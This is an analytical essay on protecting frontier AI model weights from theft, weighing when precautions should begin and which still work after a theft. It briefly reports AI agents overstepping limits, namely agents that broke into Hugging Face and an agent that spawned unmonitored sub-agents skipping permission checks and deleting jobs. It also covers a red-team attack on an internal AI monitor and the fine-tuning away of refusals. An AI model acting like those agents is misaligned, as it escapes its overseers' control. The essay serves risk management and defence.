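In a separate trial, however, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. They also found the model weak at new ideas, too optimistic, and inclined to carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic had not tested any of the biological designs in a laboratory. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but did not cross it, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

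Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were giving this priority, or that the danger was higher than for other models on the market. But it relied mostly on classifiers and access restrictions to reduce the biological risk, and stealing the weights bypasses both.

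The clearest finding on cybersecurity comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, is the first it has designated "Critical" in that area. A model can meet this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

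OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model built working attacks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. The published scores come from a version with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. A thief could try to go further by retraining the model.

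| Model | How testers got round the safeguards | Further training for harm | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Trained away the refusals | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | Below "High" in both |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Used a version without training to refuse | None described | Treated as CB-1, near the border of CB-2 |
| Astra, September 2026 | Used the access level for vetted defenders | None described | Critical in cybersecurity |

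Both 2026 findings should therefore count as lower estimates of what a skilled thief could do, though it is hard to say how far they fall short. The gap might be small for cybersecurity, where extra training barely helped in the gpt-oss study, but one experiment on a much weaker model is limited evidence for that.

### What the thief still needs

The weights are useless without enough computing power to run them. Companies rarely disclose how large their best models are, so any estimate needs assumptions. Suppose that running the two-terabyte file from the earlier example takes 30% more memory than the file itself, or 2.6 terabytes. If each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the thief needs 14 chips, which means two servers, since such chips usually come in servers of eight. Storing each weight less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and then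 one server is enough.

The table assumes that a full-size copy of the model handles 100 requests at once and that each chip rents for $3 an hour.

| What the thief wants to run | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed copy | 8 | about $17,000 |
| One full-size copy | 16 | about $35,000 |
| 1,000 agents working at once | 160 | about $350,000 |
| A public service handling a million requests at once | 160,000 | about $350 million |

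All of these figures could be wrong by a factor of several, but the differences between the rows are so large that this hardly matters. A criminal group could afford one copy, and many could afford a thousand agents, but almost no one could afford a public service to rival the developer's. Prices for existing models also suggest that individual attacks would be cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long attack on a simulated company network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A thief with a few half-idle servers would pay more per attempt than a large provider, but probably not enough more to be put off.

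Retraining the model would add to the thief's costs. A million dollars, the bottom of the range in the gpt-oss study, would rent about 460 chips for a month at the same price. That expense would be a much bigger obstacle for a small criminal group than for a government.

Skill is a larger obstacle, and its size depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic reported that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial expertise in both the science and the use of language models, and often many attempts. It found that the model contributed more when the user was more expert. Someone who wants a biological weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and people who can work with them, and the teams in Anthropic's trial found the model least helpful with acquisition and production. Software attacks don't require a laboratory, materials or people to handle them, so a thief could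 use a model that is dangerous mainly in cybersecurity much sooner.

A thief would also have time to work on some of the model's weaknesses. Anthropic expects that better prompts and supporting software could reduce its invented citations and its tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions.

A thief may also want to avoid detection. Renting hundreds of chips leaves records with a cloud company, but two servers are easy enough to buy and hide. Once a stolen model is in public use, its developer may recognise it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training a model to react distinctively to a secret phrase, so that the developer can type the phrase into a suspicious service and check for the reaction. This works only if the developer can query the stolen copy, so it would not expose a thief who keeps the model private. A careful thief might also train the reaction away.

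### A state, a criminal group and a leaker

A state that keeps the model has the computing power and staff to exploit it fully. The harm depends on a few decisions by one government, but those could include using Astra-like abilities against another country's critical systems or Mythos-like abilities in a weapons programme. CB-2 is the important threshold for such a thief, since a state can already hire people with basic training. A state with good spies but weak AI companies gains most, because it has no comparable model.

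Banerjee suggests, in a list of motives written in about an hour, that a state might value an unreleased model most as a research tool. If an internal model made its developer's AI research five times faster, a country that stole it could speed up its own research and overtake others. The fivefold speedup is hypothetical, though. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Banerjee also doubts that the thief would learn much from the weights about how to build the next model, since they reveal the architecture and little else.

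A criminal group can sell the file or use the model for its own attacks. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay more than $100 million for the weights but is unsure they are worth that much. A buyer will also want proof that the file is genuine, and the seller cannot stop the buyer from passing on copies. Selling access to a running model would let the group keep control of the file, but it would require more hardware and give the developer a service to investigate. Using the model quietly for break-ins and extortion may well be easier. Either way, the harm is likely to be financial at first, but it becomes much worse if a buyer has aims other than money.

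An anonymous leaker needs no chips, specialist staff or customers. Once the file is online, access expands from a handful of people to everyone. Some of those people will have an undergraduate science degree and want to do terrible things, so CB-1 becomes the threshold to watch. Most people could not run a two-terabyte model at home, but rented servers and smaller compressed versions would let many of them use it. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish the model, because doing so would reveal the theft and harm its diplomatic relations, so the leaker is more likely to be an ideologically motivated insider or hacker.

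These differences make a single figure for "the harm of theft" misleading. A model at CB-1 but well short of CB-2 is most dangerous if someone leaks it, whereas one that mainly helps experts is most dangerous if a state keeps it. A developer therefore has to consider which thieves could use each ability its tests reveal.

### Does theft add much when open models are close behind?

All this may overstate the damage, because a thief could instead download an open model that is nearly as good. The relevant quantity is marginal harm, the harm a stolen model adds to what the thief could do with openly available models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5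 and GPT-5.5. Banerjee concludes that frontier weights are not worth much extra if open models are only a couple of months behind.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which needs only the model's outputs. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI, as quoted by CyberScoop. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and said the activity had begun by late 2024, and that China rejected the claims. If rivals can gain so much through distillation,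 they may seem to have little reason to steal the weights.

The gap may, however, be wider than average in the abilities that matter most. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai. AISI found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tests of single skills, but was nearly seven months behind on long attacks through a simulated network, which are closer to what a real attacker does. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

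Epoch AI's figures also cast doubt on the opinion, mentioned earlier, that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. A lag of 6 to 7 months in mid-October puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of mid-April at the latest, about two months before Mythos 5 appeared. The gap may not be large, since Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, its April model.

There is also good evidence on the other side. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the lag in cybersecurity seems to be shrinking. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Open models can already do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A thief may not need a better model to attack ordinary targets that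 are slow to update.

Biology is the largest unknown. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The gpt-oss study is some evidence that the gap was small, at least in 2025, because an existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The researchers retrained only their own model, which probably made its lead over other open models look larger than it was. But no open model at the time came with evidence like Anthropic's rice exercise, so a small gap in 2025 is only a weak reason to expect one for Mythos 5.

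Distillation, too, may miss the abilities that make a stolen model dangerous, because anyone who distils a model through its API sees only the answers its safeguards allow. When someone using Fable 5 through Anthropic's apps asks for help with high-risk biology or cybersecurity, classifiers pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. A rival that collected those answers would mostly be copying Opus 4.8, while someone who stole the weights would get Mythos 5. Anthropic also added classifiers that look for distillation attempts.

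Yet dangerous skills may come with general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology data in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, and Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model without this restriction. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. If a model can acquire biological skill with much less biological data, a distiller who copies general reasoning and coding may get a good part of the dangerous skill too. The same study found that general faults held gpt-oss back in hacking.

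The quality of the copies is much less certain than the effort companies are putting into making them. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, which leaves open whether they do. Z.ai makes the strongest open models for cybersecurity and is among the companies that the US agencies accuse, but that does not show how much of its GLM models' skill came from distillation.

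A small marginal harm can still warrant caution. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could give everyone "High" or "Critical" capability without any single release looking dangerous. The same could happen with thefts, so developers need to look at a model's absolute abilities as well as its lead. Even a few months' lag can be valuable to defenders. AISI describes it as time to find and fix weaknesses, with the help of the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A theft takes away some or all of that time.

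The objection is weakest at the end of training. AISI measures the lag between release dates, but a thief who takes a finished model does not have to wait for its release. If the developer uses the model internally for three months before release, and open models catch up seven months after release, the thief is ahead of open models for ten months, two and a half times Epoch AI's average lag. The lead will be shorter if a rival has already released an equally good model. Outsiders cannot distill the model until they can query it, which they can never do if it stays inside the company, as Anthropic's Model 2 has.

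## Deciding whether the end of training should count as a trigger

A trigger is an event that makes a stated precaution mandatory. If the end of training is a trigger, a developer must apply its release-level precautions to a finished model even if it never plans to release it. Theft resembles an open-weight release, so the developer can start by estimating what fraction of the harm from publishing the weights it should expect from theft if it doesn't release the model.

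### Theft as a fraction of an open release

Let $H$ be the marginal harm of publishing the weights on the day training ends. For each class of attacker $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance of theft in a year and $s_i$ the share of $H$ that this kind of thief would cause. Let $T$ be the exposure period in years. The expected harm from theft is

$$E = H \sum_i s_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^T\right]$$

The bracket is the chance of at least one theft by that class during the period.

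These numbers are illustrative. States have a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a year, but would do a fifth of the harm of an open release because they would keep the model to themselves. Criminals have a 2% chance, but would do four fifths of the harm because they might sell or leak the file. The higher chance for states is consistent with what The Free Press Journal reported about OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences. The exposure period is either four months, which is Epoch AI's average lag for open models, or two years, in case open models take much longer to catch up.

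| | States | Criminals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft in a year | 10% | 2% | |
| Share of open-release harm | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Chance of theft in four months | 3.5% | 0.7% | |
| Expected harm, four months | 0.7% of $H$ | 0.5% of $H$ | 1.2% of $H$ |
| Chance of theft in two years | 19% | 4.0% | |
| Expected harm, two years | 3.8% of $H$ | 3.2% of $H$ | 7.0% of $H$ |

The formula assigns the same harm to a theft in the last week of the exposure period as to one on the first day. If harm is instead proportional to how long the thief stays ahead of open models, a theft halfway through does half as much, and the totals fall to about 0.6% and 3.6%. Holding $H$ fixed also understates the difference between the two periods. A model that open models need two years to match is further ahead than one they match in four months, so publishing it at the start of the period would do more harm.

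The shares above suit a model at Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which does most harm when it spreads widely. For a model near CB-2, the shares could instead be 0.8 for states and 0.2 for criminals. Expected harm would then rise to 2.9% of $H$ over four months and 16% over two years, because states, the likelier thieves, would also do more harm with the model.

### When one per cent is too much

Whether 1.2% is a lot depends on $H$ and on how much risk the developer will accept. Suppose testers conclude that publishing the weights would have a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills a million people. The chance of that attack through theft over four months is then 1.2% of 1%, or about 1 in 8,000. If the developer's limit is 1 in 10,000 for each model, it has to act. But if the worst result of publication would be an extra $1 billion of fraud, the expected loss from theft is at most $12 million,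 and a developer could reasonably take only cheap measures.

Most developers have not published the maximum risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. The study scored only written commitments, so a company may have a private limit, and some policies have changed since. But when OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it gave no number either. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated limit still has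 one, implied by the precautions it chooses, but that outsiders find an implied limit hard to examine.

A developer that has stated a limit can see which inputs would change its decision. The next table starts from the four-month example, with a 1% chance that publication leads to the attack, and changes one input at a time. The limit stays at 1 in 10,000.

| Change to the example | Expected harm | Chance of the attack through theft | Over the limit? |
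|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% of $H$ | 1 in 8,000 | Yes |
| Late thefts count for less | 0.6% | 1 in 16,000 | No |
| State theft chance of 1% a year | 0.6% | 1 in 17,000 | No |
| State theft chance of 20% a year | 2.0% | 1 in 5,000 | Yes |
| Exposure of ten months | 3.0% | 1 in 3,300 | Yes |
| Exposure of two years | 7.0% | 1 in 1,400 | Yes |
| Chance of 0.1% that publication leads to the attack | 1.2% | 1 in 80,000 | No |

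The harm of publication affects the result most, because estimates of it can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. The length of exposure comes next. Specialists disagree most about the chance of theft by states, but raising it from 1% to 20% a year only roughly triples the result at four months. A developer with limited time should therefore test what the model can do without safeguards before debating how likely Chinese or Russian hackers are to steal it.

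A developer can also work out how low the risk of theft would have to be for waiting to be acceptable. If the wait is four months, the risk stays below the limit only if the chance of state theft is under about 7% a year. If it is two years, the risk from criminals alone is three times the limit, so waiting would be wrong even if no state ever tried to steal the weights. With the original numbers, the risk reaches the limit a little over three months after training ends. A developer could then reasonably leave the precautions until its release review if that review will happen within a month, but not if it plans to use the model internally for a year.

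### Acting without probabilities

A precautionary rule avoids all these estimates. It could require the developer to take release-level precautions as soon as training ends if someone could plausibly steal the weights and a thief could plausibly use them to do grave and irreversible harm.

Companies have used rules of this kind to judge what a model can do. Under a version of its safety policy that took effect in May 2025 and has since been replaced, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a dangerous threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. The company accepted that it might apply strong safeguards for a long time to models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Its testers also had to assume that thieves might take the weights, so they had to test models without refusal training.

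OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in August 2026. Within days of new internal tests on Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability. It strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights, isolated its testing environments and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The suspicion was right, but one case is weak evidence of how often such suspicions are right.

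With the illustrative numbers, waiting those 25 days for confirmation would have added expected harm of about 0.25% of $H$. That is a small fraction, but the developer could not have known in advance that confirmation would take only 25 days. A precautionary rule is most useful while tests are running and $H$ could still turn out to be enormous.

The rule and the calculation agree in extreme cases. Both call for early action if a model could help kill millions and will sit on the company's servers for a year, and neither does if the model is plainly too weak to do grave harm. They also agree on cheap measures, since a small expected harm is enough to justify a small expense.

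The rule and the calculation give different answers for models that are dangerous in themselves but add little to what anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated human expert score. Someone who stole the closed model's weights that month could plausibly have used them for grave harm, and nobody could have taken the copy back, so the rule would have required precautions. The calculation would have put $H$ near zero on this measure, because an attacker could already download something almost as good.

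The rule also ignores the burden of precautions and how long a model's lead will last. A model that open models will match next month gets the same treatment as one with a two-year lead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These measures show that precautions during development can slow a company considerably, although OpenAI took most of them to stop models from misbehaving, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, rather than to prevent theft.

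Delay can be dangerous too. OpenAI argues that models with strong hacking skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. If that is right, holding back such a model could plausibly lead to grave and irreversible harm, and a rule that forbids every plausible disaster would forbid both holding the model back and using it. The usual solution is to compare how likely the two disasters are, which still requires estimating probabilities.

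Even Anthropic's 2025 rule depended on an estimate of this sort. Its stronger security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them do harm. In the formula, this amounts to setting $s$ close to zero for those states. That was defensible for a model that mainly helps people with basic training, but it is much harder to defend for Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to be near the threshold for helping expert teams.

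One weakness of the calculation is that a developer that wants to wait can choose numbers that favor waiting. Dividing both theft rates in the example by ten lowers the four-month figure to 0.12% of $H$, and the record of known thefts cannot rule out rates that low. A sensible compromise is to use the precautionary rule for capability, presuming that a model is dangerous until tests without safeguards show that it is not, and to use the calculation for expensive measures such as halting work. The developer should publish the ranges it used along with the result.

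### Objections to the end of training as the moment

**The trigger comes too late.** A developer saves intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a thief could steal one. The last few may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If the checkpoints from the final month are just as dangerous as the finished model, the exposure period in the example grows from four months to five, and expected harm rises from 1.2% to 1.5% of $H$.

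The objection is correct about protecting the weights, and developers have already responded to it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company encrypts the checkpoints of Astra and similar models. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further. Once a model needed the stronger security standard, the company would pause training of any other model that reached comparable ability until that standard was in place. Training could then continue even if the safeguards for customers were not ready. That division seems right, because a model can be stolen before customers have the access they would need to misuse it. A late trigger is less of a problem for tests and sign-offs, which cannot finish until the model is complete.

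Most models are harmless, and developers train many that they never release, so a full review of each would waste a great deal of effort. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license advanced AI models much as American regulators certify aircraft, would exempt models trained with less than $10^{26}$ computing operations. This filter is easy to apply and works before training starts, but it becomes less reliable as small models improve. According to the proposal, Mistral-7B, a model of late 2023 with seven billion weights, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Thieves would care about ability, and a small new model may be more capable than a large old one.

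A filter based on ability works better. Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing when a model's performance in risky fields improved as much as it would with four times the computing power, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It measured the change from the last fully tested model, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger testing. A developer would also need to run the quick test with safeguards removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with and without safeguards widens with scale. A filter run only on the version with safeguards would therefore be most misleading for the largest models.

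With such a filter, the end of training triggers a short test for most models and the full set of precautions for a few. A new model that is barely stronger than one already stored on the same systems also adds little risk, because a thief who can reach one can probably reach the other. The new model should get the same protections as the older one.

The end of training is hard to identify because training now continues long after a model is usable. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, six days before it released Astra. If the end of training meant the end of all further training, the trigger might never fire, and a developer could delay it by leaving one run open.

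The definition of the end of training used here avoids this because it counts any version that staff can put to work, whatever happens to it next. Further training can then produce a new model that needs a new check, and the developer can use the fourfold or six-month rule to decide when. Both figures are somewhat arbitrary, and Anthropic said it used calendar time only because it had no good measure of what fine-tuning adds. But a rough rule fixed in advance is much harder to evade than a judgement made while a product team is waiting.

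**A review on the last day of training can be useful even if the developer cannot stop the theft.** A determined state may get the weights whatever the developer does, but the developer can still lower $H$ by helping defenders prepare. In the example of the attack that kills a million people, halving the chance that such an attack succeeds would reduce the risk from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 16,000, below the developer's limit. The developer can also shorten $T$ by deleting every copy of the weights before a theft happens, which Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for as a last resort.

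Testing helps developers decide which models to protect most, though it does not itself stop theft. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its protection of Astra's weights because of its test results. The objection does hold for filters on customers' requests, because turning them on early for a model without customers would not protect it from theft.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world, so it may seem sensible to save the strictest precautions until then.

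Suppose a model spends three months inside the company and another seven on sale before open models catch up, and suppose release doubles each class's yearly chance of theft. Expected harm over the ten months is then 5.2% of $H$, and a little under a fifth of that (0.9% of $H$) comes from the three internal months. This supports a second check at release, when the developer should raise its estimate of $p$, but the earlier check is still needed because even 0.9% of $H$ can be intolerable when $H$ is very large. If the developer never releases the model, all of the risk comes from the internal period.

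### Forecasts, checkpoint tests and internal deployment

Other moments could serve as the trigger instead, and each has advantages that the end of training lacks.

| Moment | What the developer knows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | The abilities it expects | The model may surprise it |
| Tests at checkpoints | The abilities of an unfinished model | Later training can add more |
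| End of training | The abilities of a complete model | Thieves may already have a checkpoint |
| Internal deployment | The same, plus early experience of use | The weights may sit unprotected until someone uses them |

A forecast is the only trigger that comes before there is anything to steal. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train a large model. It would have to predict how well the model would perform at successive checkpoints, with a range for each prediction, and the predictions would determine the security required during training. The developer would have reason to be accurate, because an overestimate would make it pay for protection it does not need and an underestimate would risk a pause or closer scrutiny. Under the proposal, a first version of the system might cover only approval before sale, with approval before training added once models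 become more tempting to thieves.

Researchers can predict a model's general error rate fairly well from its size and training data, but dangerous skills are harder to forecast because they can appear suddenly. Anthropic called its own forecasts "informal" in 2025. Whatever OpenAI had forecast, it had to pause work on Astra in August 2026 because some of that work did not meet the controls that the new test results called for. These problems are a good reason to add a safety margin to forecasts, but companies still need forecasts because they cannot install strong security in the week that training ends.

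Testing checkpoints lets the developer measure some of what it would otherwise have to guess, while it can still stop training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for tests during development as well as before deployment, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared typically include testing during training. But a mid-training checkpoint may not yet follow instructions or use tools, so it can look much weaker than it would after a few days of fine-tuning. Testers have to do that fine-tuning themselves, as *Certified Safe* recommends, and repeat it at each checkpoint. A weak result also goes out of date quickly, since the next month of training may add the missing skill.

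A trigger at internal deployment has the advantage of a fairly clear date, because someone has to give staff access. The company can also make that step depend on a test. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, before internal use. Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure, after which the company suspended access and wrote new tests.

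But that gate works better against the dangers of internal use than against theft, since a thief can take weights that nobody has used yet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes internal models as high-value targets for theft. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the trigger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that drug companies must send the American regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing, while AI developers' internal use produces no such signal.

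For theft, the most defensible schedule spreads the precautions over training, internal deployment and release. The forecast should set the security that protects the weights during training, and checkpoint tests should raise that security if the model turns out stronger than expected. The end of training should be the deadline for testing the complete model without its safeguards and for a named person to decide, on the record, whether the expected harm is within the company's limit. Internal deployment and release can then add checks for the new risks each brings. The end-of-training deadline gives the company a fixed date for finding anything the earlier tests missed, and little will be left to do by then if the forecast and checkpoint tests have worked well.

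## Choosing precautions that still work if the weights are taken

Meeting an early deadline does little good if the developer chooses the wrong precautions. Most release-level precautions assume that customers' requests pass through the developer's servers, which a thief would bypass. Other precautions still work no matter who holds the weights, and a few make the weights harder to steal or less useful once stolen.

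### What theft does to each precaution

| Precaution | After a theft | Worth doing when training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The thief runs the model without them | Not against theft |
| Account bans and identity checks | The thief needs no account | Not against theft |
| Usage monitoring | The developer sees none of the thief's requests | Not against theft |
| Terms of use | The thief ignores them | Not against theft |
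| Refusal training | The thief removes it by fine-tuning | Not against theft |
| Capability tests without safeguards | The results describe what the thief has | Yes |
| Outside review | The findings still hold | Yes |
| Notice to government | Officials already know what the model can do | Yes |
| Preparation by defenders | The fixes stay in place | Yes |

Models that anyone can download give the best evidence for the upper half of the table. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the best safety training. Legal terms do no better. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it, and someone who steals weights is unlikely to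 follow a licence either. There is still reason to switch on filters and monitoring early, because they help against misuse by the developer's own staff.

Capability tests run before a theft are still useful afterward, because that is when the developer most needs the results. The developer could test its own copy after the theft, but the thief could be using the stolen copy in the meantime. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity. If someone had stolen Astra on the first of those days, OpenAI would have spent more than three weeks warning other companies without knowing how serious the danger was.

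Outside reviewers can find weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. Audits of Anthropic's first design for its ASL-3 protections produced important suggestions for improving it, according to the company's May 2025 report. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had patched by August. Reviewers can attack the defences around the weights in the same way, although that system monitors models rather than thieves.

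Notifying the government takes little effort and may be the only way a developer learns of a theft by a state. Agencies that follow foreign hackers might see signs of a stolen model before its developer does, but they would have trouble recognising them if they had never heard of the model. Because the notice makes the model less secret, it should describe what the model can do and whom to call, but leave out where the weights are and how the company protects them. A developer has to be more careful about whom it tells in a country whose own intelligence services might want the weights.

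None of these four measures makes theft less likely. To reduce that risk, a developer has to change how it stores, moves or trains the model.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The weights can be stolen from any place that stores them. Suppose each place has a 1% chance of losing them in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with 20 places and about 3% with three. In practice the risks are not independent, since one stolen administrator's account may give access to several places, but a developer can change the number of copies in an afternoon.

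The best time to limit the number of sites that hold the weights is before release. Anthropic's Risk Report shows that in February 2026 the company served Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A commercial model has to be near its customers, but a model that only staff use can stay at one or two sites, and the developer can use technical controls of the kind Anthropic lists to stop anyone from writing the weights to storage elsewhere.

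Limiting the number of people who can access the weights works similarly. Under the two-party control described in Anthropic's May 2025 report, an employee who needed the weights logged in with a physical security key, gave a reason, and got authorisation from a second person at that moment. The permission then expired automatically. A thief who took over one employee's account could request access but couldn't get it without the second person's approval.

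This takes researchers' time, and the whole security programme takes much more time and staff. Anthropic introduced over 100 new controls for ASL-3 and had 5.2% of its employees in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range its own standard anticipated.

Requiring a second person's approval fails when that person approves everything or is in on the theft, or when someone forgets that software has access too. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them was under the company's automated monitoring. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which Anthropic believes was a mistake. A list of people with access to the weights would not have included these agents.

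### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's limit on outgoing data depends on the size of the weights file. If the systems that hold a two-terabyte model can send out only 1 GB a day, the transfer takes

$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ GB}}{1 \text{ GB per day}} = 2{,}000 \text{ days},$$

or about five and a half years. By then the model would be worth very little. In January 2026, however, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compression could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss, which would cut the 2,000 days to somewhere between 125 and 20.

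The limit therefore works mainly by giving the developer time to notice the transfer. If monitoring has a fixed chance $d$ of catching the transfer on any day, a transfer lasting $T$ days finishes unnoticed with probability $(1-d)^T$.

| Length of transfer | Unnoticed, if $d$ is 1% a day | Unnoticed, if $d$ is 10% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 days | practically zero | practically zero |
| 125 days | 28% | practically zero |
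| 20 days | 82% | 12% |

Even poor monitoring is enough when the weight file is large, but a strict transfer limit does little to protect a small file unless someone is also watching closely. A developer should therefore set the limit based on the smallest usable file, then test whether its staff notice a transfer.

A tight limit on outgoing data is much easier to keep before release. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes of text, so a limit of 1 GB a day allows about 330,000 answers. A popular public service would exceed that many times over, but a model that serves only staff inside the company's network needs to send out very little. At release the developer has to raise the limit, and the large flow of legitimate traffic makes a small theft harder to detect.

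The drawbacks are mostly inconvenience. Staff can no longer move large files between data centres at will, and the developer has to find out what its systems send and why. Anthropic counted the latter as a benefit because it made the company better at detecting and responding to intrusions. In May 2025 it called its limits "preliminary" and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The limits don't stop a thief who finds a route they don't cover.

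### Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in use

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing prevents this with processors that keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside a protected area of the chip. Before the weights arrive, the chip sends a separate key server a signed statement of which program it is running. The server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the developer has approved that program.

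Of the measures here, encrypting the weights comes closest to making a completed theft harmless, because a thief who copies the file without the key has two terabytes of unreadable data. It would also address the worry that staff at a cloud company could take the weights from machines they run, since those staff would not have the key.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the six measures the group rated most cost-effective, which suggests that experts expect both to be expensive. The hardware module is still something to "design and build", so no developer can count on having one when its current training run ends.

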